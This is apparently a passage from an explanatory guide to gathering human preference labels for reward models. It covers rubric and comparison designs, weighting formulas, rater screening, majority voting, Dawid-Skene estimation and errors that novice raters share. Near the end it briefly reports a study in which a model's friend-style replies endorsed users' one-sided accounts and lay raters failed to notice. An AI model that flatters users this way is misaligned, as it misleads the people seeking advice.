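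The clinician has to decide whether the advice is safe for this man, whether either answer leaves out something he needs to know, and how serious A's mistake is compared with B's poor link. Novices can speed this up by listing the products each answer recommends and the medical facts in the question. A clinician who sees "potassium chloride" beside "lisinopril" and "kidney disease" will probably spot the problem in seconds. The clinician still needs to read both answers, because the novices may have missed something important.

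The clinician can also pass some of this work to novices by writing criteria in advance. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and lay users to write criteria for answers about nutrition and maths teaching, first after reading only the prompt and again after seeing a model's answer. Experts concentrated on facts and on preventing misconceptions, and often came up with their criteria from the prompt alone. Lay users paid more attention to presentation and ease of use.

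For the salt question, a clinician might write, "The answer must warn that salt substitutes can contain potassium." Any careful reader can then see that B gives this warning and A doesn't. This turns a medical judgement into a reading task, but it has the same blind spot as the specialists' criteria in *LegalRewardBench*.

After seeing an answer, participants in Szymanski and colleagues' study tended to write criteria about what it contained. A clinician who writes criteria only after reading both answers may therefore overlook a warning that both omit.

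### Written guidance and research tools

Raters can also choose an overall winner with the relevant criteria in front of them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI tested how much this helps. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. They had the same raters check additional preference pairs under three conditions and trained a new reward model on each set.

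| What raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Stated attributes and guidelines as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Language models wrote the attributes and guidelines, which described the kind of task, how objective and controversial the preference was, what a good answer should contain, and how to judge the particular pair. Under the full protocol, raters had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other questions but had to make the final decision themselves.

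Each condition used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the raters started. The gain of 0.4 could easily be noise, and the extra 0.7 from written guidance is not much larger than the initial difference. The gain of 3.2 is much more convincing, so the experiment provides stronger evidence for research tools than for written criteria.

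Tools seem to help mainly with facts. Liu and colleagues checked how often different methods reproduced labels that people had already verified. On objective questions, people without language models matched 81% of these labels, while people and models together matched 87%. On subjective questions, the figures were 76% and 77%. The verified labels came from people who had used such tools, which probably favored the combined method, yet it gained only one percentage point on subjective questions.

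Fewer than 20 trained annotators rated the pairs, with help from some of the researchers. The raters were not specialists in every subject they judged, and the team found language models more reliable than its raters on maths and code. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At these prices, giving raters a search engine and a few minutes to use it seems worth the expense.

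In an earlier version of the project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to the original training data and got almost no improvement. By contrast, a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best previous open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. Language models and reward models did most of the selection for the curated set, guided by a smaller set of human labels.

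### When an overall comparison works better

Dividing a judgement into parts can also make it worse. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared overall choices with rubrics, which list criteria that earn or lose points. Its raters were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, so the results apply only indirectly to novices.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. The prompts asked for more or less analytical depth, precision, nuance and other general qualities. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored each one with a rubric written by legal experts.

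Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubrics did. After the researchers combined the lawyers' judgements on each task, the average rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Individual judgements were less accurate. Lawyers chose the intended winner in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put the better answer ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

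Much of this advantage may come from length, since the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons, with the weaker answer replaced by a new version longer than the better one. The lawyers chose the better answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

If length helps a longer answer as much as it hurts a shorter one, its effect is half the difference between these figures, or 13.3 percentage points. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so about two thirds of it was associated with length. Without that effect, the success rate would be 57.0%, much closer to the rubrics' 54.2%. However, the two figures come from different sets of answers, and rubric scores may also have benefited from length.

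Preferring longer answers is a common rater error, but a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the intended winner in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have paid less attention to length or judged answers by different standards.

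The rubrics may also have been a poor match for this test. They awarded points for specific elements of an answer, while the researchers had varied more general qualities. When the researchers compared answers from different quality levels on one criterion at a time, the scores tied in about three quarters of cases.

The results are still a good reason to keep the overall comparison, especially when people can recognise quality more easily than they can define it. Rubrics can show why one answer lost, which a reviewer needs to know before correcting a label or rewriting the instructions.

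### Recombining the judgements

Reward models usually need a single preference, so the project has to combine the partial judgements. The strictest method requires an answer to pass every check. In the salt example, this rejects both answers because A is unsafe and B's link doesn't support its warning. A project that needs a winner then has to rank the failures by seriousness.

Another method is to multiply each score s_k by a weight w_k and add the results:

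R = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n

If all five tasks in the salt example have a weight of 1, A gets 4 points and B gets 3.75, so A wins even though the clinician correctly marked it as unsafe. B wins only if the clinician's judgement has a weight above 1.25. In practice, a project would probably let a serious safety failure rule out an answer regardless of its other scores.

Developers can also learn the weights from pairs that already have an overall label, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

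P(A better than B) = σ( Σ w_k [s_k(A) − s_k(B)] )

Hou and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model of this kind to 12,249 preferences from researchers who had compared answers to scientific questions. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to be preferred if its sources were one standard deviation more varied than the other answer's, and 3.5 points less likely if it had one standard deviation more citations.

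Learned weights reflect what the original raters valued. If novices chose the overall winners and were impressed by A's clarity and supporting link, the formula would undervalue safety. It would be better to learn the weights from clinicians' choices, although rare dangers may appear in too few pairs to give a reliable weight.

Sparrow combined an overall preference with the separate rules. To select the best of several possible replies, the team calculated

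σ(preference score − average preference score) × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

where p_k is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule k. The second part is the geometric mean of the rule scores, which makes a single violation surprisingly cheap when there are many rules. Suppose a reply has a 99% chance of following each of 22 rules but only a 5% chance of following the last one. Its geometric mean is 0.87, compared with 0.99 for a reply that scores 99% on all 23. If the safer reply has an average preference score, the other one can still win if raters would prefer it about 57% of the time. Without the final root, its combined rule score would be just 0.04, compared with 0.79 for the safer reply.

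For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues instead averaged the rule scores, put the average and the preference score on a similar scale, and added them. The average is also lenient. In the same example, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.95 before scaling.

### How errors accumulate

Each additional check gives a rater another chance to make a mistake. If a rater is right 95% of the time on each check, and the errors are independent, the rater will get all five checks on an answer right 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Comparing two answers takes ten checks, which lowers the probability to 60%. To get all five checks on one answer right 95% of the time, a rater would need to be about 99% accurate on each.

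Independent errors are close to the worst case here. The probability that all five checks are right is between 75% and 95%, no matter how the errors are related. It is highest when the mistakes all occur on the same answers, but that helps little if those are the difficult answers that most need checking.

When an answer must pass every check, these errors mostly cause good answers to be rejected. An answer that meets all five requirements has a 23% chance of failing at least one check by mistake. An answer that breaks exactly one requirement has only a 4% chance of passing, because the rater must miss that problem and get the other four checks right (0.05 × 0.95⁴). This trade-off is sensible for a safety screen but less attractive for general preference data, since the project loses many good answers.

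Adding up the scores is less sensitive to errors, especially when the answers differ by more than one requirement. Suppose A meets all five requirements and B meets three. With equal weights and the same independent errors, A scores higher 96% of the time, B scores higher only 0.3% of the time, and the rest are ties. If B meets four requirements, A scores higher 78% of the time, the answers tie 19% of the time, and B scores higher about 3% of the time.

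### Qualities that no task covers

More accurate raters cannot make up for a missing question. In the salt example, if nobody asks about potassium, the four novice judgements are all correct but produce the wrong winner, and adding more raters makes that result more certain. Yang and colleagues make the same point about rubrics. With enough raters, the average score settles on what the rubric measures, even if that differs from the quality the project cares about.

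Sparrow's developers looked for gaps in its rules by asking some raters to provoke any kind of harm, not just break a particular rule. At least 19 of these 566 conversations revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered, including misinformation and dangerous information. A general question therefore helped find new rules, even though raters agreed less about the answer.

Some problems can be found only by looking across many answers, rather than checking one at a time. A chatbot might never make a sexist statement yet rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. On a test of social stereotypes, Sparrow's average bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, where 0 means no bias towards or against stereotypes.

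Other problems arise from how the parts fit together. In Bernstein and colleagues' shortening test, one worker removed an explanation in brackets, while another removed the main phrase from a matching part of the same sentence. Each cut was reasonable, but together they made the sentence inconsistent. Similarly, raters who check an answer one claim at a time can miss a misleading overall impression.

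Asking raters for an overall preference as well as the smaller tasks gives them a chance to notice such problems, provided they know what the smaller tasks are meant to catch. Many of the people who chose Sparrow's best replies had never worked on the rule checks, and Glaese and colleagues suspected that these raters sometimes unknowingly rewarded replies that broke the rules.

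## Screening novice raters and combining their votes

After cutting its comparisons into small tasks, a project still has to find people who can do them and combine several people's answers into one label. Yang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023) describe both steps in detail in *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts*. They sorted Reddit posts about opioids into six categories, such as medical use, addiction and recovery. These labels aren't preferences, but a preference project can screen its raters in the same way.

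### Tests before the work starts

Specialists in substance use labelled 600 posts. The team then gave 250 of these to 85 workers on Mechanical Turk and kept the ten who matched the specialists more than 60% of the time. This pass mark is stricter than it sounds, because random guessing among the six categories scores 17% and always choosing the most common category scores about 35%. All 85 workers had a 98% success rate on earlier work, so a good record on the platform was a poor guide to performance on this task.

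Testing on this scale requires a lot of labeling. If every candidate finished, the test took 21,250 labels, compared with 6,750 for the real work, which used three labels for each of 2,250 posts.

Shorter tests cost less but let more weak raters through. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how AI models count details in pictures, required candidates to answer at least eight test questions with 87.5% accuracy. The team did not require a perfect score because that would have excluded about a fifth of otherwise excellent raters for a single mistake. Raters who are right 97% of the time would miss a perfect score roughly that often (1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22). However, someone who is right only 75% of the time still has a 37% chance of getting at least seven out of eight.

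Pass rates and pass marks vary widely. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) tested 787 people on 20 expert-labelled samples and kept 167. *RiskCueBench* (2026), a benchmark on early signs of danger in videos, required more than 98% agreement with experts on the categories of 50 videos. If each video had one category, a single mistake meant failure. Such a strict pass mark may be reasonable for recognising arson, but on preference pairs it would mostly select people who share the test writer's taste.

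After the test, the opioid team sent the ten successful candidates explanations of the cases where they had disagreed with the specialists. It is hard to tell how much this helped. The trained raters' Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.47, about the same as the 0.46 among four specialists on an earlier batch. But the two groups could have similar internal agreement and still label posts differently. A model that Yang and colleagues trained on the novices' labels matched 80.9% of new novice labels but only 71.4% of specialist labels. The two test sets contained different posts, which may account for some of the gap.

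### Checks during the work

A candidate who was careful on the test may become less careful later, so projects mix gold items into the ordinary work. Suppose each rater gets 20 gold items with two options each, and the project removes anyone who gets fewer than 14 right. This rule removes 94% of raters who choose at random, but also 9% of raters whose true accuracy is 80%. Testing each rater on more gold items before deciding would reduce both errors, but careless raters would produce more bad labels in the meantime.

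Preference pairs make poor gold items when careful people can reasonably disagree about them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a reward model to build the gold set. A reward model can find pairs with a very large gap in reward, on which almost everyone should agree. These pairs are useful for catching raters who aren't reading, but they are little help in identifying who can judge difficult cases. If the reward model overrates long answers, the gold set may also penalise raters who don't overrate them.

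*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recommends giving raters a random selection of their items a second time. Suppose a careful rater agrees with an expert on 65% of pairs, because their tastes differ, but repeats their earlier choice on 90%. Someone choosing at random would score 50% on both checks, so the repeated items distinguish the careful rater from the random one more clearly, and they take no expert time. However, this check measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a rater who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score.

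Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found inconsistencies in two datasets of human ratings. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. The first rater probably had no preference about something as slight as a greeting, so a project should test consistency with more substantial items.

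Some projects compare raters with each other instead. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* excludes raters whose scores correlate below 0.60 with the other raters' scores. This takes little effort, but it can remove a rater who is right when the others all make the same mistake.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine the remaining raters' labels is to take the majority. If an odd number of raters, n, are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

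P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of raters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. For three raters with 80% accuracy, this gives 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or 89.6%. For five it gives 94.2%.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) showed that the gain from majority voting depends heavily on how accurate the raters are. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time. Raters who are right 90% of the time reach 97% with three votes, so more votes can add little. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, three votes lower the accuracy to 35%. Combining raters of different abilities can also give worse results than using the best rater alone. For example, if three raters are right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, their majority vote is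 right only 80% of the time, so the project would do better to use the first rater alone.

These figures assume independent errors. In a simple model of dependence, all the raters make the same judgement with probability c and judge independently otherwise. Their judgements are 80% accurate in both cases. The correlation between any two raters' errors is then c, and the accuracy of a majority vote of three raters is 0.8c + 0.896(1 − c).

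| Correlation c | Three raters | Five raters | Limit with unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 86.7% | 89.9% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 87.1% | 90% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.5, going from one rater to five adds 7 percentage points instead of 14. The model also somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because it spreads shared mistakes evenly over all the pairs. If some pairs contain a dangerous error that each rater has only a 20% chance of noticing, a majority vote of three independent raters gets those pairs right 10% of the time, and a vote of five only 6%.

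Majorities can still be quite reliable. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual raters was 0.65, while the raters' average kappa with one another was 0.47. One would expect this if much of the raters' disagreement was random error, which voting reduces. But the comparison relied on one expert, and any mistake the expert shared with the crowd would count as agreement.

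### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Majority voting gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the raters' reliability and the true labels together, without gold items.

Each item has a true label that nobody has observed, and each rater has a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often they give each label for each true label. Suppose a rater checks whether answers are safe:

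| True label | Rater chooses "safe" | Rater chooses "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95% | 5% |
| Unsafe | 40% | 60% |

When this rater chooses "unsafe", the answer's odds of being unsafe rise by a factor of 12 (0.60 / 0.05). When the rater chooses "safe", the odds of it being safe rise by a factor of only 2.4 (0.95 / 0.40). A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. To combine several raters, the method assumes that their errors are independent once the true label t is fixed:

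P(t | votes) ∝ P(t) × P(vote 1 | t) × P(vote 2 | t) × …

Estimating either the confusion matrices or the true labels requires the other, so the algorithm alternates between them. It starts from the majority labels and calculates each rater's matrix as if those labels were correct. It then uses the matrices to calculate a new probability for each label, recalculates the matrices from these probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stabilise. This is an example of a general procedure called expectation maximisation (EM).

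Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tim label the same 80 preference pairs. All three agree on 43. Rosa disagrees with the other two on 7 pairs, Sam on 15 and Tim on 15. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that A and B are equally likely to be better and that each rater's accuracy is the same whichever is better. Each rater's matrix then reduces to one number, their accuracy.

Rosa matches the majority on 73 of the 80 pairs (91.3%), and Sam and Tim each match it on 65 (81.3%). On the other seven pairs, Rosa disagrees with both Sam and Tim. Her vote gives odds of 0.9125 / 0.0875 = 10.4 in favour of her label, and their two votes give odds of (0.8125 / 0.1875)² = 18.8 in favour of theirs. Rosa's chance of being right is therefore 10.4 / (10.4 + 18.8), or 36%. The next round counts each of these seven pairs as 36% correct for Rosa and 64% correct for Sam and Tim, and weights every other pair by its own probabilities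 in the same way.

| Round | Rosa's accuracy | Sam's and Tim's accuracy | Chance that Rosa is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 36% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 77.9% | 44% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 76.9% | 48% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 76.6% | 51% |
| Final | 95% | 75% | 68% |

By the fourth round, Rosa outvotes the other two because she agrees with each of them on 72.5% of pairs, while they agree with each other on only 62.5%. The simplest explanation is that she is usually right and they make separate mistakes.

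This inference fails if Sam and Tim make the same mistakes. Suppose the final figures are the truth, and we add 20 pairs on which both men choose a longer but worse answer while Rosa chooses correctly. Rosa is then right on 96 of 100 pairs, and Sam and Tim on 60 each. But the algorithm estimates Rosa's accuracy at 63% and theirs at 82%. On all 27 pairs where she disagrees with both men, it estimates a 92% chance that their label is right.

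The Dawid-Skene method cannot recover the truth when most raters share a mistake, because it uses only their votes. In the original example, the votes would fit just as well if every true label were reversed and the raters' accuracies were 5%, 25% and 25%. The algorithm reaches the sensible answer only because it starts from the majority vote.

Gold items can supply the missing evidence, as long as they include pairs on which raters make the same mistake. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) estimated each worker's confusion matrix from expert-labelled items instead of other workers' votes. This raised accuracy over simple voting by an average of 4.0 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 3.4 points on deciding which of two events came first.

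The method also needs many labels from each rater. With six categories, each confusion matrix has 30 independent numbers, and Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that the number of labels needed grows with the square of the number of categories. Preference pairs need far fewer labels, but if a project shuffles which answer appears as A, a matrix of As and Bs can't show that a rater prefers longer answers. The method works better for scoped tasks with fixed labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

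Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, apply EM to choices by ordinary chatbot users, who can't be asked to complete gold or repeated items. They show each user answers from two different models and estimate attentiveness from how often the user chooses the stronger one:

P(user chooses stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins among fully attentive people. If a user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, the user may be fully attentive and the models close in quality (η = 1, μ = 0.6), or the user may be mostly guessing even though attentive people would always choose the stronger model (η = 0.2, μ = 1). Both cases produce the same share of votes, so Cai and Li suggest having experts or engineers label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. Even with that estimate, someone who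 sincerely prefers the weaker model's style will look inattentive.

### More labels or more pairs

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) describes the choice under a fixed budget: 12,000 labels can cover 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times. With independent raters at 80% accuracy, the first option yields 9,600 correct labels and 2,400 wrong ones. The second yields about 3,580 correct and 420 wrong after a majority vote. Which set trains a better model depends on how much label noise harms the model and how much the model benefits from more varied items.

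In an early study, Snow and colleagues had crowd workers rate the emotions in news headlines. On average, the combined ratings of four workers matched one expert's, as measured by correlation with the other experts. Two workers were enough for anger, but surprise took nine, and even ten fell short on fear. When the team trained simple models on 100 headlines, though, models trained on one novice label per headline did better than those trained on one expert's labels for five of the seven ratings. Snow and colleagues suggest this happened because the novice labels came from several people, whose individual biases partly cancelled out. A project that can afford only one label per pair should therefore still spread the work over many raters.

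In simulations with 12 datasets, Sheng and colleagues found that when labels were noisy, relabelling existing items could be better than labelling new ones, even if the new items cost nothing. The advantage grew when new items were expensive. Giving extra labels to uncertain items worked better than giving every item the same number of labels.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a different conclusion by using the trained model to assess the raters. Standard Dawid-Skene estimation fails with one label per item, because every rater matches the "majority" perfectly. Khetan and colleagues first train a model on the raw labels, then give less weight to raters who often disagree with its predictions and retrain it.

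With this method and a large enough dataset, their theory favours labelling each item once if raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, single labels were best even when raters were much less accurate. With real crowd labels of objects in photographs, a fixed budget of 35,000 labels also gave the best results when each picture got only one.

These experiments treated new items as free. New preference pairs nearly are, since models write the answers cheaply and most of the cost is in reading them. But raters can fall short of the theoretical threshold, as BeaverTails raters probably did when judging helpfulness. If most raters prefer longer answers, the model that combines their votes will learn this preference and give the most weight to the raters who share it.

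One label per pair seems to be common in RLHF. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs. Each pair has two labels from crowd workers and two from people with graduate degrees in the relevant field, and the team keeps one of the four at random to imitate typical RLHF data. Adding more pairs may not help by itself. Liu and colleagues found this with their unchecked data, though they didn't test repeated labels as an alternative.

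Tiered projects have another reason to collect more than one label per item, which is to find disagreements for a higher tier to settle. Multiple votes also don't have to be reduced to a single winner. Sheng and colleagues describe training on a copy of the item for each label, weighted by that label's share of the votes. With a two-to-one split, a reward model is then trained toward a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.7, instead of toward a clear win.

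### What filtering removes

Removing raters can change the labels substantially. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's decision on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half.

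One interpretation is that filtering removed noise. Someone who rates one reactor request at 100 and a nearly identical one at 0 hasn't given a usable opinion. Careless ratings could also explain why the inconsistent raters looked lenient, because random scores average about 50, which lowers the mean on prompts most people consider very harmful.

The other interpretation is that filtering removed people with more permissive views. The scale itself partly links consistency to severity, because a person who rates everything at 100 can never be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. Some of that variation may reflect good judgement, since in four of the study's seven pairs of similar prompts, one prompt did deserve a higher score. If the people removed were mostly lenient but thoughtful, a model trained on the filtered dataset would refuse more requests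 than the original group wanted.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. This makes it less likely that the filter excluded a particular demographic group, but it could still have removed raters who shared an opinion about harm. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so the inconsistent raters' leniency may not account for all of the 18.6%. It is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

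A project could retest the removed raters several weeks later on slightly reworded versions of the affected prompts. The filter has removed an opinion if they give the same lenient scores, and mostly noise if their scores vary widely.

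## Errors that novices share

Screening and voting reduce mistakes that differ from one rater to the next, but they don't help with a pair that most raters would get wrong.

Average accuracy hides this problem. Suppose a batch has 80 pairs that 95% of raters would get right and 20 pairs that only 20% would get right. A single rater's accuracy is then 80%, as in the earlier voting examples, but more votes achieve very little:

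| Votes per pair | 80% accuracy on every pair | 95% on 80 pairs, 20% on the other 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

On the 20 difficult pairs, all three raters choose the wrong answer about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so many of these errors don't produce a split vote. Such pairs tend to arise when an obvious feature favours the worse answer and the flaw that matters is hard to check.

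### Judging by what is easy to see

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 answers, most of them from language models, for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. Other workers gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and details that misrepresented the prompt lowered it much less.

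Hosking and colleagues planted some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the planted answers, although the same model had written both and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgments. A rater with a narrow question may therefore still answer it from a general impression, which limits what scoped tasks can achieve. Attention tests wouldn't catch this, since these raters passed them.

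In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. They labelled 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers underreported factual errors, especially when the answers sounded confident. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

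The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers that used complex language, but the workers' estimates hardly changed. The workers missed this useful cue and responded to confidence, which was misleading. The researchers testing the hypothesis also supplied the reference labels, so the labels may be biased too. Even so, confidence seems to seriously mislead novices, because in people it often accompanies knowledge, while a language model can sound confident without it.

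Length is a similar cue, and even the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seemed to respond to it. The evidence on citations is weaker. Raters in Hou and colleagues' study slightly preferred answers with fewer citations, but they were researchers with access to the sources. Every answer they compared had at least one citation, so their choices can't show whether people are more impressed by an answer with citations than by one without.

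In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, PhD-level annotators tended to reject answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. A novice could spot this flaw without opening the sources, but might also approve a neat, consistent list of sources that don't support the answer.

### Measured gaps between novices and experts

Two often-quoted agreement figures date from 2022 and are now of historical interest. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) reported that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Anthropic had chosen the workers mainly for the variety and sophistication of their conversations with the model, and had not filtered them by agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) reported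 that OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

These percentages measure different things, since one compares workers with researchers and the other compares workers with their peers. Experts also disagree among themselves. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work on text summaries in which researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so nobody should expect novices to match an expert on every pair.

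A project can use all three kinds of agreement to look for shared mistakes. If two people with accuracies a and b make independent errors on two-way choices, their rate of agreement, P, satisfies

2P − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If raters made mistakes independently, researchers who agree with each other 73% of the time would each be right about 84% of the time. Workers who agree with those researchers 63% of the time would be right about 69% of the time, and two such workers would agree on only 57% of pairs. If the workers agree much more often than that, they probably share mistakes or tastes that the researchers don't have. The 73% comes from a different task, so these numbers are rough, but any project could run this test on a few hundred pairs that two novices and two experts have all labelled.

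Software is better at finding labels that don't fit a pattern. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data released by Anthropic. On average, the models disagreed with the human label on about a quarter of the training pairs. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study for a test, and the rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

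On the 500 validation pairs where the reward models disagreed most strongly with the human label, GPT-4's choice matched that label only 16% of the time. However, this method can find mistakes only if they stand out from the rest of the data, so it would miss mistakes that most raters make.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) compared two groups of human raters on 209 pairs of answers, covering subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group came from the general public. The paper calls the other group domain experts, but its members were highly educated in-house annotators who had completed several rounds of training. For each pair, raters could choose either answer or call a tie.

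The groups gave the same label on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. Among pairs with a clear preference, Yan and colleagues found 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite choices. This implies that when both groups named a winner, they agreed about 92% of the time (77 / 83.5). They mostly disagreed about whether either answer was better, and a project that forces a choice would record many of these cases as ordinary disagreements.

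The same researchers report that GPT-4 agreed with the in-house group 64% of the time and present this as worse than the public raters' 70%. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4 because its figure comes from 85 pairs that the team selected with a focus on cases where the two human groups disagreed.

More recent studies also suggest that AI models can outperform untrained raters on some judgements. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, had 468 crowd workers rate 900 answers, with about five ratings per answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 and the workers' average.

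The workers' low agreement points mostly to random error. But when the researchers inspected cases where o3 and the workers differed, they tended to agree with o3. They suggest that the workers may have lacked subject knowledge or time for each task. If so, the workers probably shared some mistakes, but this conclusion depends on the researchers' own judgment of the answers.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison with specialists in *What Users Cannot See*. They collected almost 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. In some conditions, they told the model to respond as a close friend or a licensed therapist. They wanted to know when a reply endorsed the user's account of events, for example by agreeing that a partner was entirely to blame.

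A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified. It correctly cleared 86% of the replies without an endorsement (the specificity). At these rates, if 300 of 1,000 replies endorsed the user's account, the lay majority would catch 180, miss 120 and wrongly flag another 98. It would flag 278 replies, close to the true 300, so checking only the overall rate would not reveal the errors.

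Friend-style replies endorsed users' accounts more often than the model's default replies and offered fewer alternative interpretations. Therapist-style replies did the opposite. Yet lay raters found the styles about equally helpful and desirable. Their overall preferences would therefore give a reward model very little information about a difference that the clinically trained raters could see. Two AI judges agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters. For this task, a novice majority may be a poorer first tier than a language model with clear definitions.

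### Time limits, pay and strain

Working conditions can lead raters to make the same errors. When they all face a tight time limit, they are likely to skip the slowest step, which is often checking facts, and tend to rely on the same visible cues.

Pay can make novice raters more likely to choose the more confident answer without checking it. Suppose a platform pays $15 an hour, allows five minutes per pair and pays nothing for a pair that takes longer. A rater who spends eight minutes looking up a drug interaction earns nothing, while one who quickly picks the more confident answer earns $1.25. Gold items don't correct this incentive if raters can pass them without looking anything up.

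The communications expert who spoke to Bianet worked under similar rules. After her client cut the time per task and brought in more workers, her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. Her colleagues worried that a single poorly rated task could end their contracts. People in their position have a reason to give the answer they expect a reviewer to approve, even when they believe it is wrong. But her account doesn't show how the pressure affected the labels, and she was a credentialed professional, not a novice.

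*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on a survey of 160 American data workers, suggests that such pressure is common. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. The survey also found that 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and it records workers' opinions rather than measured errors. But inadequate training is a plausible cause of shared mistakes, because people who have to guess what an instruction means may well guess the same way.

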